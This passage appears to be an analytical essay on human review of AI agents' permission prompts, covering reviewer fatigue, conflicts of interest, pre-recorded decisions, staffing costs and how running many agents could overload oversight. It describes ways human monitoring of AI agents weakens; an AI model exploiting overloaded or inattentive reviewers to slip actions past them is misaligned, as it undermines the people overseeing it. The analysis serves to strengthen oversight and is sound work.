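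Evidence from other fields supports the reasons for these proposals better than the proposals themselves. Attention fades in some monitoring jobs, so breaks and rotation are sensible precautions, but rest alone won't help people who miss most dangerous commands even when fresh. Doctors' detection of bowel growths fell after their clinics adopted AI, which suggests that skills may fade but doesn't show how much practice would preserve them.

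The reason to separate reviewers from those who gain by approval is that the person answering a permission prompt usually wants the job done, and refusing delays their own work. An independent reviewer doesn't have that conflict but knows less about what the user asked for, and the user may check less carefully once somebody else is responsible. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of these staffing arrangements with people who supervise AI agents, and they call for researchers to evaluate their proposals.

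They also suggest asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. But reviewers may not stick to that decision. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. If a person has already ruled out an action, it may be safer for the software to refuse it than to ask again.

Separate reviewers would also be expensive. Suppose 50 programmers each receive 200 permission prompts a day, and a careful answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all would take 83 hours a day, which would require 14 full-time reviewers if each can concentrate for six hours. If access limits and automated review cut this to five serious requests per programmer a day, four reviewers could spend five minutes on each request.

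Even that arrangement could fail as companies run more agents at once. One possible failure listed in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. If each of the 50 programmers ran ten agents instead of one, and each agent still produced five serious requests a day, the company would need 35 reviewers. A programmer who works alone would have no separate reviewer.
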